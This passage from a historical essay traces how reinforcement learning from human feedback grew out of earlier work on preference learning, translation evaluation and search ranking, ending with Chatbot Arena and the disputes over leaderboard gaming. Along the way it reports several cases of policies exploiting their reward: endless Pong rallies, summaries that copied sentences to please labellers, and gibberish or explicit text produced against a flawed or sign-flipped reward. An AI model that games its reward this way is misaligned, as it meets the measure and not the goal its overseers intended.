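| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

Human feedback made learning much faster but did not produce the best player. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they could not improve the program further. This limit may have come from the trainers or from the simple model, a weighted sum of features. Tetris is also a poor case for human feedback, because a computer can easily play thousands of games and count the cleared lines itself. TAMER is more useful when each attempt takes a lot of time or money, or when the task has no score.

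Results also depended on the trainer. Nineteen people trained programs for Mountain Car. The programs of the five best trainers consistently beat a conventional learner, while those of the five worst did somewhat worse than a well-tuned conventional learner.

Like Tesauro's backgammon program, TAMER could score every possible move, so it did not need to train a separate policy. This approach doesn't carry over to language models, because there are too many possible answers to score each one.

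### Comparing whole behaviours

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves and stop praising moves they praised earlier. Comparing two attempts side by side avoids this problem because the person judges both by the same standard. The person also doesn't need to know which moves made one attempt better. The disadvantage is that the person gives only one judgment for hundreds of moves.

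Researchers developed this idea as preference-based reinforcement learning. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, one of the two groups that introduced it, were interested in swarms of robots. An expert can hardly write a reward for each robot in a swarm or steer them all by hand, but can often tell which of two swarms is behaving better. In their *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), the robots demonstrate a policy and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The program fits a scoring function to these answers and uses it to find the next policy to demonstrate. In 2012 the group reported that the program could learn simple tasks competently from a couple of dozen comparisons if it chose its demonstrations carefully.

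Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and two colleagues objected to numerical rewards in principle. Their *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) uses a simulated cancer treatment as one example. A designer using numerical rewards has to decide how many points to deduct for a patient's death and how many for side effects, and any such numbers are arbitrary. Fürnkranz and colleagues instead ranked outcomes in pairs. Survival was better than death, and if both patients survived, one treatment was better only if it did at least as well on both tumour size and side effects. Otherwise the program recorded no preference.

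To learn from such rankings, the program tried each possible action from the same state, followed its current policy to the end and compared the results. It then learned to rank the actions directly. It had no reward model, so it was less like RLHF than TAMER in this respect.

Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli shortened the behaviours that people had to compare. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), the expert sees two short runs that begin in the same state and picks the better one. The program assumes that the expert has an ideal policy in mind and prefers whichever run is closer to it. It tracks which policies fit the answers so far and selects pairs that should help to distinguish between those policies. On four standard control problems, this method needed substantially fewer questions than choosing pairs at random.

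Christiano and colleagues followed a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues when they asked people to compare clips. The evidence for the method in 2012 was limited because Wilson and colleagues used a simulated expert. Fürnkranz and colleagues also computed their preferences from simulated outcomes, so neither experiment could show how well the methods would work with people who get bored or contradict themselves.

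### Ranking in translation contests

Machine translation researchers had plenty of human judges. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) held a yearly contest between translation systems. But developers mostly relied on automatic measures such as BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a machine translation shares with a human one. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) showed how misleading these measures could be. Entries from the company SYSTRAN came first 32 per cent of the time in the human evaluation but only 2 per cent of the time in the automatic one.

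Human judges scored each translation out of five for adequacy, meaning how much of the original's content it kept, and again for fluency, but they had no guidance on how many grammatical errors separated a 3 from a 4. Some made up their own rules, and others used the scores to rank the translations. In 2007 the organisers therefore also asked judges to rank up to five translations of the same sentence, with ties allowed. In a third task, judges ranked only the translations of a highlighted phrase.

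To compare the tasks, Callison-Burch and colleagues used kappa, which corrects agreement for chance in the same way that PARADISE corrected task success. Two judges who rank a pair of translations can say that the first is better, that the second is better or that they are equal, so they would agree a third of the time by guessing. They actually agreed 58.2 per cent of the time, which gives

kappa = (0.582 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.37

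A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Task | Kappa between two judges | Kappa for one judge asked twice | Average time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency score | 0.25 | 0.54 | 26 seconds for both scores |
| Adequacy score | 0.23 | 0.47 | |
| Ranking sentences | 0.37 | 0.62 | 20 seconds |
| Ranking phrases | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11 seconds |

Ranking was faster and more consistent than scoring, but some of the gain in consistency arose because a ranking records less detail than a five-point score. When Callison-Burch and colleagues used the scores only to see which translation each judge had scored higher, kappa rose to 0.28 for fluency and 0.31 for adequacy. Asking judges for a ranking directly raised kappa only about 0.06 above the adequacy figure.

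WMT dropped the two scores after 2007 and ranked sentences every year until 2016. According to WMT's *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation* (2016), 150 judges spent 939 hours on the task that year. Each ranking of five translations provided ten pairwise comparisons, which the organisers converted into system scores with TrueSkill, a rating method designed for online games. Agreement between judges was still low. For translations from Czech into English, they agreed on 51 per cent of comparisons, compared with 35 per cent expected by chance, a kappa of roughly 0.25.

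In the same year WMT tried a new kind of absolute rating called direct assessment. A judge sees one translation next to a correct one and moves a slider between 0 and 100. The organisers then standardise the scores by subtracting each judge's average and dividing by that judge's spread. For example, if a harsh judge averages 45 and a lenient judge averages 70, both with a spread of 15, a translation that gets 60 from the first and 85 from the second ends up with +1 from both.

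Graham (2016) reported in *Direct Assessment* that direct assessment put the systems in nearly the same order as ranking did, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.997. She estimated that ranking took about eight hours of work per system and direct assessment about two and a half. Judges also needed to know only the language of the translation, so WMT could hire crowdworkers to assess translations into English, though it had too few for most other languages.

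Direct assessment became the official method in 2017. The two methods' results were highly correlated, so choosing the cheaper one was sensible, although the correlation doesn't show that either was right. WMT could tolerate a lot of disagreement over single sentences because, like TREC, it averaged many judgements of each system.

### Star ratings at eBay

eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish and invited shoppers to give the translations one to five stars. The ratings cost the company almost nothing. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to train a translation system on 148,000 of them, covering 69,412 titles. Earlier experiments of this kind, including the one by Nguyen and colleagues, had used simulated ratings.

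The researchers first had three bilingual experts rate 1,000 of the titles. The experts' average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave one title, for a packet of bean seeds, a single star, while the experts gave it an average of 4.66. eBay had not told shoppers what the stars meant, and some may have been rating the photograph, the product or the seller. The experts also agreed little with each other (kappa 0.12). Most of the titles were strings of keywords, which are probably hard to grade.

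Before training, the system had a BLEU score of 28.38. Training directly on the shoppers' star ratings lowered the score to 28.19. Training on random ratings gave the same result, so the system had learned nothing from the shoppers' ratings.

Adding a reward model made the results worse. The model's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.1 with real ratings, and it greatly overrated translations with serious faults. Training the translation system against it raised the system's predicted rating by about 1.5 points from 53.9, but the BLEU score barely changed, and the number of edits needed to correct the output rose from 58 to 64 per 100 words. Developers of language models now use a penalty to prevent this kind of failure.

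Kreutzer and colleagues then trained the system to imitate only the translations with five stars, and BLEU rose to 34.35. An equally large random selection of translations produced 34.16, and using all of them produced 34.47. The stars contributed nothing to the improvement, which came from training the system on product titles for the first time.

Shoppers' searches were more useful. When someone searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. The researchers took titles that shoppers had clicked on and rewarded the system for each word that matched the original query. If a shopper had typed "candado" for a bicycle lock, the system got a higher reward for "candado" than for "cerradura", another word for lock. Compared with training on the same titles without the reward, this raised the match between titles and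 queries from 63 to 68 per cent. BLEU rose only from 34.39 to 34.52, so the main benefit was better word choice.

Like Joachims's clicks, this feedback came from people pursuing their own aims, who had no reason to answer carelessly. The click was only part of the information, since the shoppers had also typed the words they wanted to see.

### Ratings and comparisons under controlled conditions

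The eBay result did not show whether the problem was human ratings in general or ratings from shoppers who had no instructions. In their other 2018 study, Kreutzer and colleagues asked university students fluent in German and English to judge translated sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated 800 translations on a five-point scale, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs. The researchers repeated some items to check whether each student judged them consistently.

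Agreement between students, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.24 for the comparisons. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Standardising each student's ratings raised their alpha to 0.28, but no similar correction exists for comparisons. Individual students were more consistent in comparisons (0.51) than in ratings (0.40), although this difference could have been due to chance. The students also found comparisons slightly easier, except when both translations were bad in similar ways.

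The researchers trained one reward model to predict the standardised ratings and another on the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula as Christiano and colleagues had. Because 800 translations are very few for a neural network, both models also practised on 90,000 other translations with automatic scores. Each reward model then trained a translation system:

| Source of the reward | BLEU |
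|---|---|
| None (the starting system) | 27.0 |
| The 800 human ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on automatic scores for the same 800 translations | 28.2 |
| Automatic scores for every new translation | 32.5 |

The reward model more than doubled the gain from the human ratings, because it could score translations that no student had seen. The students' ratings were also almost as useful as automatic scores calculated for the same sentences from correct translations. The much higher score in the last row suggests that the shortage of feedback was a bigger obstacle than the noise in it.

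The students did not agree particularly well, so careful instructions alone probably don't explain why their ratings worked when the shoppers' did not. Averaging may have helped, since the researchers averaged several students' ratings for each translation, while two-thirds of the eBay titles had only one. Dropping the eight least consistent students raised alpha to 0.51 but left BLEU at 28.1, perhaps because averaging had already removed much of the noise.

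Ratings beat comparisons by only 0.3 BLEU points, and the comparisons provided half as many judgements of the same translations. The researchers tested the final systems only with automatic measures, so the study does not show whether people would have preferred the results. It does, however, undermine the assumption that comparisons are always more reliable.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reviews both studies and criticises work on summaries and language models for promoting comparisons without evaluating how reliable they were. The criticism is a little unfair to Stiennon and colleagues, who had checked how often their labellers agreed with OpenAI's researchers. But they had not trained a second reward model on absolute ratings to see which kind of judgement worked better.

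## How the parts became reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2017 to 2022

In the preference-based experiments of 2011 and 2012, agents learned simple behaviour, mostly from simulated judgements. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, collected comparisons from real people and combined them with deep reinforcement learning, in which large neural networks learn to act by trial and error. By 2022 OpenAI had used the method to train language models to follow general instructions.

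### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The 2017 system had a policy, which controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari video game, and a reward model. The policy acted and learned from the reward model's scores while people compared pairs of short clips of its behaviour and the reward model learned from their choices. People could also call two clips equal or decline to compare them.

The reward model assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum. If clip A's rewards add up to 1.2 and clip B's to 0.2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the figure to 0.9 × 73 + 5, or about 71 per cent. The prediction therefore never rises above 95 per cent, however large the gap between the scores, so one careless answer can't cause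 a large correction to the model.

People judged less than 1 per cent of what the policy did. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. In Qbert the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training a similar algorithm on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars.

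Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage and $25 in computing. Human feedback had become cheap enough for training a large network.

The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. They made the comparisons themselves, so the experiment does not show whether contractors with written instructions could have taught the robot to do a backflip.

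The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons during training. When they used only comparisons from the start of a run, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal, and its training data included no examples of the endless rallies this would encourage.

Christiano and colleagues described their method as the same basic approach that Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had used in 2012. The earlier group had asked people to compare whole runs, while Christiano and colleagues used clips, which let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

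### Language models and the labellers who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time. They built the reward model from a copy of GPT-2, so it had already been trained on a large amount of text before it was trained on human judgements. Labellers chose the best of four texts instead of the better of two, because reading the prompt took time and, once they had read it, they could judge several answers. The predicted probability that a labeller would choose a given text was e^score for that text divided by the sum of e^score for all four. With only two texts, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

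In an earlier version, Ziegler and colleagues had asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often used the scale differently, and their standards drifted as the policy changed. Lazy labellers could also pass the quality checks by giving common scores such as 7 and 8. Food researchers had complained of "rubber yardsticks" in the 1950s, and Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers' standards drifted. Ziegler and colleagues cited neither and seem to have rediscovered both problems in their own data.

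The first two tasks were to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. Training on 20,000 comparisons instead made no clear difference.

Summaries were harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied whole sentences from its source, doing so 71 per cent of the time for posts from the discussion site Reddit and 98 per cent of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people 96 per cent of the time for the posts and 84 per cent for the articles. But they slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences.

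Summaries that copied were more often accurate. The researchers checked two sets of 30 summaries from each model and found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human summaries. OpenAI had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying. But accuracy can't fully explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

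The researchers picked the same text as each other about 60 per cent of the time, but agreed with the labellers only about 40 per cent. They concluded that the labellers had not been judging the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn. The same pool of labellers also evaluated the finished model, so the problem could not be seen in its high scores. Google had a similar difficulty with its search ratings.

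### Why a text generator needs a penalty

The penalty for straying from the starting model was not OpenAI's invention. Ziegler and colleagues took it from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to train systems that composed music and held conversations. The reward for a text became

score − β × ln(policy's probability of the text / starting model's probability of the text)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the texts the policy generates is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Researchers therefore call this term the KL penalty.

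Ziegler and colleagues gave a formula for the best policy under this reward. The policy should write each text with a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose a model can write only three texts, and the reward model badly overrates one that is gibberish:

| Text | Starting probability | Score | Probability with β = 1 | Probability with β = 0.5 | Probability with no penalty |
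|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull but correct | 60% | 0 | 33% | 2% | 0% |
| Good | 39.9% | 1 | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Gibberish | 0.1% | 5 | 8% | 86% | 100% |

The policy mostly writes the good text with the stronger penalty, but halving the penalty makes gibberish the most common output. Ziegler and colleagues saw something similar when they removed the penalty in a test that used an automatic classifier, trained on product reviews, to reward positive text. The policy wrote strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

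A search ranker is less exposed to this danger because it can put gibberish first only if somebody has published it. Even content farms had to produce articles and wait for visitors, whereas a policy gets an exact score for everything it writes and can try a million texts in one training run. Choosing the best of a few outputs, as SPoT did, is also fairly safe. If the starting model writes the gibberish once in a thousand attempts, ten outputs have only about a 1 per cent chance of including it.

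Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty also encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of settling on one kind of answer. In the style tasks, it kept the text coherent and on topic, qualities labellers had not been asked to judge.

The penalty does not ensure that the policy is trained toward a good goal. A programming error at OpenAI once reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed the policy toward low scores while keeping its language natural. OpenAI had told labellers to give low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

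### Closer supervision of the labellers

In their 2020 work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues concentrated on the quality of the judgements. They switched from collecting comparisons continuously to collecting them in large batches, which gave them time to check the data. They compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions, then trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and held video calls about disagreements. Labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the post it summarised, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it.

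The resulting dataset contained 64,832 comparisons. On one set of summaries, labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. The difference is within the margin of error, so the labellers predicted a researcher's opinion about as well as another researcher did. Across all the training data, agreement was about 73 per cent.

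Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent, but they still usually collected one judgement per pair to cover more pairs. Leaving out the less reliable labellers did not improve the reward model. Kreutzer and colleagues had similarly found that dropping inconsistent students did not improve the translations.

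Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those written by the Reddit users 61 per cent of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, trained to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. Part of the gain came from writing longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the preference for the models trained on feedback by about five percentage points, but labellers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version to the users' summaries about 65 per cent of the time.

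The comparison with the supervised model was not entirely fair. The supervised model had learned from what Reddit users wrote, while the model trained with reinforcement learning benefited from thousands of hours of paid work. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have labellers write a similar quantity of good summaries for the supervised model to imitate. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better human data rather than reinforcement learning.

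The reward model picked up details that earlier systems built on hand-chosen features would easily have missed. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. The reward model also exaggerated a human bias towards longer summaries. When a labeller improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time.

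### From summaries to general instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used almost the same method for a much wider range of tasks. OpenAI's customers had been asking its models to write stories, brainstorm ideas, answer questions and rewrite text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the models' attempts. OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT.

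Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers at a time, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When they mixed all the pairs together, the reward model memorised the training data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model then processed each answer only once, which also greatly reduced computation. Microsoft's researchers had similarly reduced computation in 2006 by training search rankers on all the pages for a query together. Ouyang and colleagues did not cite that work.

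Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 model of the same size 85 per cent of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions, the figure was 71 per cent. Labellers preferred even an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 per cent of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

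This study partly resolves the doubt about the 2020 comparison. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 73 per cent of the time over a supervised model trained on the contractors' own examples. The two models still differed in how much human work went into them, since the examples covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000.

Another group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT by similar margins. Reward models trained on some of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices 72.4 per cent of the time and the other labellers' choices 69.6 per cent of the time. The models had therefore learned more than the tastes of a few individuals. But both groups of contractors came from the same suppliers, so the test is weak evidence of how the wider public would have judged the answers.

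Like Google's search guidelines, OpenAI's instructions to labellers in effect described the product, but they also had side effects on the model's manner. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspected that this was partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

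Training on human preferences made the model worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. A stronger KL penalty did not fully fix this, and it lowered the reward. Mixing in some of the text from GPT-3's original training worked better, but did not recover all of the lost performance.

### Whom the papers cited

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their reward modelling "was developed in prior work on learning to rank". They cited the textbook, the papers by Fuhr and Joachims, and a 1994 paper by Bartell, Cottrell and Belew on combining several search systems. Taken alone, their statement suggests that RLHF got its reward model from search engines.

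The other three papers make this less likely:

| Paper | Work cited on paired comparison and choice | Work cited on search or learning to rank | Tesauro, SPoT or PARADISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Bradley and Terry, Luce, Shepard, Elo | none | none |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | none | none | none |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | none | five works | none |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | none | none | none |

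By 2020 OpenAI had been training reward models on comparisons for three years. Christiano and Amodei worked on the 2017, 2019 and 2020 projects, and in 2017 they and their co-authors had credited the formula to Bradley and Terry. The 2020 project also went back from four options to two, the number Christiano had used in 2017. The formula therefore probably came to OpenAI through statistics and preference-based reinforcement learning. The sentence about learning to rank looks like an acknowledgement, made after the method already worked, that search researchers had used similar methods first.

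None of the four papers cites RankNet, but search may still have had some influence. Learning to rank was a standard part of machine learning by 2017, so the researchers may have known about it, and they had little reason to mention it in a paper on robots.

The evidence for a direct link with Walker's telephone systems is weaker still. All four papers cite work on dialogue. Christiano and colleagues cite a 2012 paper that used preferences to learn how to control a conversation, and the later papers cite several studies that trained chatbots on human reactions. Ideas from PARADISE or SPoT could have reached OpenAI through such work, but the four reference lists contain no sign that they did. The lists also contain no sign of influence from Tesauro's 1989 program.

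The work of Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI shows a more definite link from evaluation to training. To support collecting comparisons rather than absolute ratings as training data, they cited a 2019 method for evaluating chatbots in which people compared whole conversations.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote in a footnote that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data before releasing them, but do so to make a model work well for a specific use. They said OpenAI's purpose was instead to align general-purpose models with people's intentions. They gave no examples of the wider practice, so it is unclear whether the footnote refers to search.

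### The firms that supplied the raters

Search and language models also shared at least one labour supplier, Lionbridge. Stiennon and colleagues recruited their labellers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. According to Search Engine Land's *An Interview With A Google Search Quality Rater*, Google's raters worked for contractors including Lionbridge, which claimed on its website to have more than 4,500 people rating search results. Search Engine Watch's *Can You Optimize for Google's Search Quality Raters* (2011) also names Lionbridge as a supplier.

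Lionbridge advertised for people in the United States to judge the relevance of search results. The advert did not name the client, but applicants needed a year's experience of using Gmail as their main email service, and Lionbridge preferred active users of Google+, Google's social network.

None of this shows that the same people did both jobs or that Lionbridge passed on what it had learned from Google. OpenAI used only Scale in 2019 and used Upwork and Scale in 2022, so Lionbridge's role in these projects was limited to the 2020 work.

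Google and OpenAI managed raters in similar ways. Both gave them written guidelines and made them pass a test before starting. But Stiennon and colleagues said they supervised raters more strictly because of the copying problem the year before. OpenAI might have avoided that mistake if it had learned from the search companies, so it seems more likely that its researchers worked out for themselves how to manage raters.

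The pace of work may have differed too. Google's raters reported completing 30 to 60 evaluations an hour. OpenAI paid its labellers by the hour, though it required a minimum speed. Slower work gave the labellers time to write down their interpretations and discuss difficult cases, which would be hard to arrange for thousands of search raters.

### A history that starts with economics

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the method back to the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French book of 1662 which argued that a good decision depends on the probability of an outcome as well as its value. It then covers Jeremy Bentham's attempt to weigh pleasures and pains, and the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem shows that if someone's choices between gambles obey certain rules, a single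 numerical scale can represent their preferences.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback also has roots in psychology and control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as machines. Psychologists who trained animals supplied the idea of a reward. In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed equations for choosing actions according to all the rewards that would follow, and these became the basis of reinforcement learning.

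Lambert and colleagues use this history to argue that RLHF carries risks because it applies tools designed for clear goals to a target that may not have a best answer. An engineer who wants a machine to use as little energy as possible can state the goal exactly and check whether the machine has reached it. But human preferences change over time, depend on how the options are presented, and differ between people. A reward model also combines many people's choices into one score, although economists have long disagreed about whether such a combination makes sense.

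This account explains the last step of RLHF well, since the algorithms in that step come from reinforcement learning. It explains less convincingly how OpenAI arrived at the method, because none of the four papers cites Bentham or von Neumann and Morgenstern, and only the 2017 paper cites the psychology of choice. Lambert and colleagues were mainly looking for hidden assumptions rather than trying to write a full survey, so the lack of citations does not undermine their argument about risk.

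They leave out search and learning to rank, and mention Tesauro only for TD-Gammon, not for his earlier work with human comparisons. This matters because some of their questions about raters already had partial answers. For example, they ask whether paid workers follow instructions or their own values, and whether repeated labelling changes people's preferences. Search researchers had spent decades measuring disagreement between assessors, and Google had studied what its raters missed, although it kept much of that work private.

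### What was new

By 2017 most of the parts of RLHF existed, and ELVIS had used all three steps in a simple form. ELVIS and SPoT each chose among a few options that people or another program had prepared. The biggest change was that InstructGPT could write almost anything, including kinds of answer that no rater had seen. This made the method far more useful, but it also made the KL penalty so important.

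The reward model also changed. Earlier scoring functions measured features that people had chosen, while a reward model built from a pretrained language model takes the text itself as input. Without pretraining, 64,832 comparisons would probably have been far too few to train a network to detect that two people in a story had swapped roles. Google's DeepRank also benefited from pretraining, in search.

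OpenAI's researchers could also sample new answers from the improved policy, have people compare them and train the reward model again. Search engines had long collected new clicks after every change, and Yue and Joachims had designed a system that learned continuously from clicks. In RLHF, each round also corrected a model that could then score a vast number of new texts without further human help. The Pong experiment had shown why such corrections were needed, and Ziegler and colleagues found that new comparisons mattered for summaries but not for the simpler style tasks. OpenAI repeated the process less often than its diagrams suggested, and most of the comparisons used for InstructGPT were of answers from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

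## Choosing between versions of a chatbot, 2022 to 2026

A company that trains chatbots, like a search company, usually has several candidate versions and must pick one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this for ChatGPT. It ran each candidate on fixed sets of questions covering areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff chatted with the model in what OpenAI called "vibe checks", and the company ran separate safety tests. It then gave the new version to a small number of users in a live experiment and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product.

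Google's process has most of the same parts as OpenAI's. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, corresponds to Google's rater guidelines. The resemblance is weak evidence that OpenAI copied search companies, because live experiments were routine at large web companies long before 2022.

### Chatbot Arena

The best-known public comparison of chatbots is Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in April 2023. A visitor types any question and sees answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among the site's users, lists four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

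In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose to have people compare responses because it is hard to get a large crowd to follow one grading standard. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

The researchers first used Elo ratings, which give recent games more influence. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, but a released model often stays the same, so they switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once. The site shows some pairs more often than others, so the fit gives each vote on those pairs less weight. If A meets B four times as often as it meets C, a vote between A and B counts a quarter as much as one between A and C. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range of plausible scores lies above its own range, so several models can share first place.

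To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 of the same comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up facts. Voters agreed with the students 73 to 83 per cent of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time on one pair of models and 90 per cent on another. The extra disagreement came mostly from voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. GPT-4 Turbo beat a small Llama 2 model in 81 per cent of the voters' judgements and 87 to 89 per cent of the students', so the voters got the order right but understated the gap. The check covered only models that were far apart, so it provides little evidence about close contests at the top of the leaderboard.

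Arena gave its voters no guidelines, used trained raters only for this check, and ranked models by a single score. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that many voters were probably hobbyists and researchers, and that the votes measured helpfulness but not safety.

The site closely resembles Thomas and Hawking's two-panel search page of 2006. Chiang and colleagues do not cite that work, so they probably arrived at the design separately. Their statistics have a clearer link to earlier research, since they cite Bradley and Terry, a survey of learning to rank, and work on dueling bandits.

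### Meta's 27 private versions

Arena soon became a tool for choosing between versions of a chatbot as well as comparing finished products. Companies could enter unreleased models under code names, and LMArena, the organisation then running the site, said this helped them learn what to release.

In April 2025 Meta's new Llama 4 model drew attention to the risks. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said it would also add the publicly available version.

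Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They objected mainly that a company could test many versions, see all the scores and publish only the best. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

The version with the highest score owes its place partly to quality and partly to luck. Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped. Chance could explain the gap, but chance also makes it advantageous to test several versions and keep the one that scores highest. With margins of about 20 points either way, the luckiest of ten identical versions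 would on average score about 15 points too high. Collecting four times as many votes would halve that advantage.

The two sides disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation showed a gain of about 100 points for ten versions, although they also mention about 50 points for 20. LMArena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent of comparisons, and an 11-point lead 52 per cent.

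LMArena's figure is a more realistic estimate of the gain from luck alone. LMArena pointed out that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation, and that spread determines the result. A gain of 100 points from ten versions implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, but when the researchers entered two promising versions of another model, the scores were only 38 points apart.

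Besides getting more chances at a lucky score, a company with 27 versions learns which kinds of answer voters like. LMArena regards this as a benefit, since a good test should help companies find their best models, but Singh and colleagues call it overfitting. They trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising Arena's share from nothing to 70 per cent raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena objected that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result does not show how people would have voted. The experiment still suggests that companies with more Arena data could gain an advantage limited to Arena-style questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. LMArena replied that any company could enter as many versions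 as the site had room for.

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though its official list of retired models had only 47. Retiring many chatbots leaves fewer of the indirect links that the Bradley–Terry model needs to compare old chatbots with new ones.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena, as the organisation is now called, to publish every score and limit each company to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time. Arena has done neither. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, companies can still test several unreleased versions and get the results privately.

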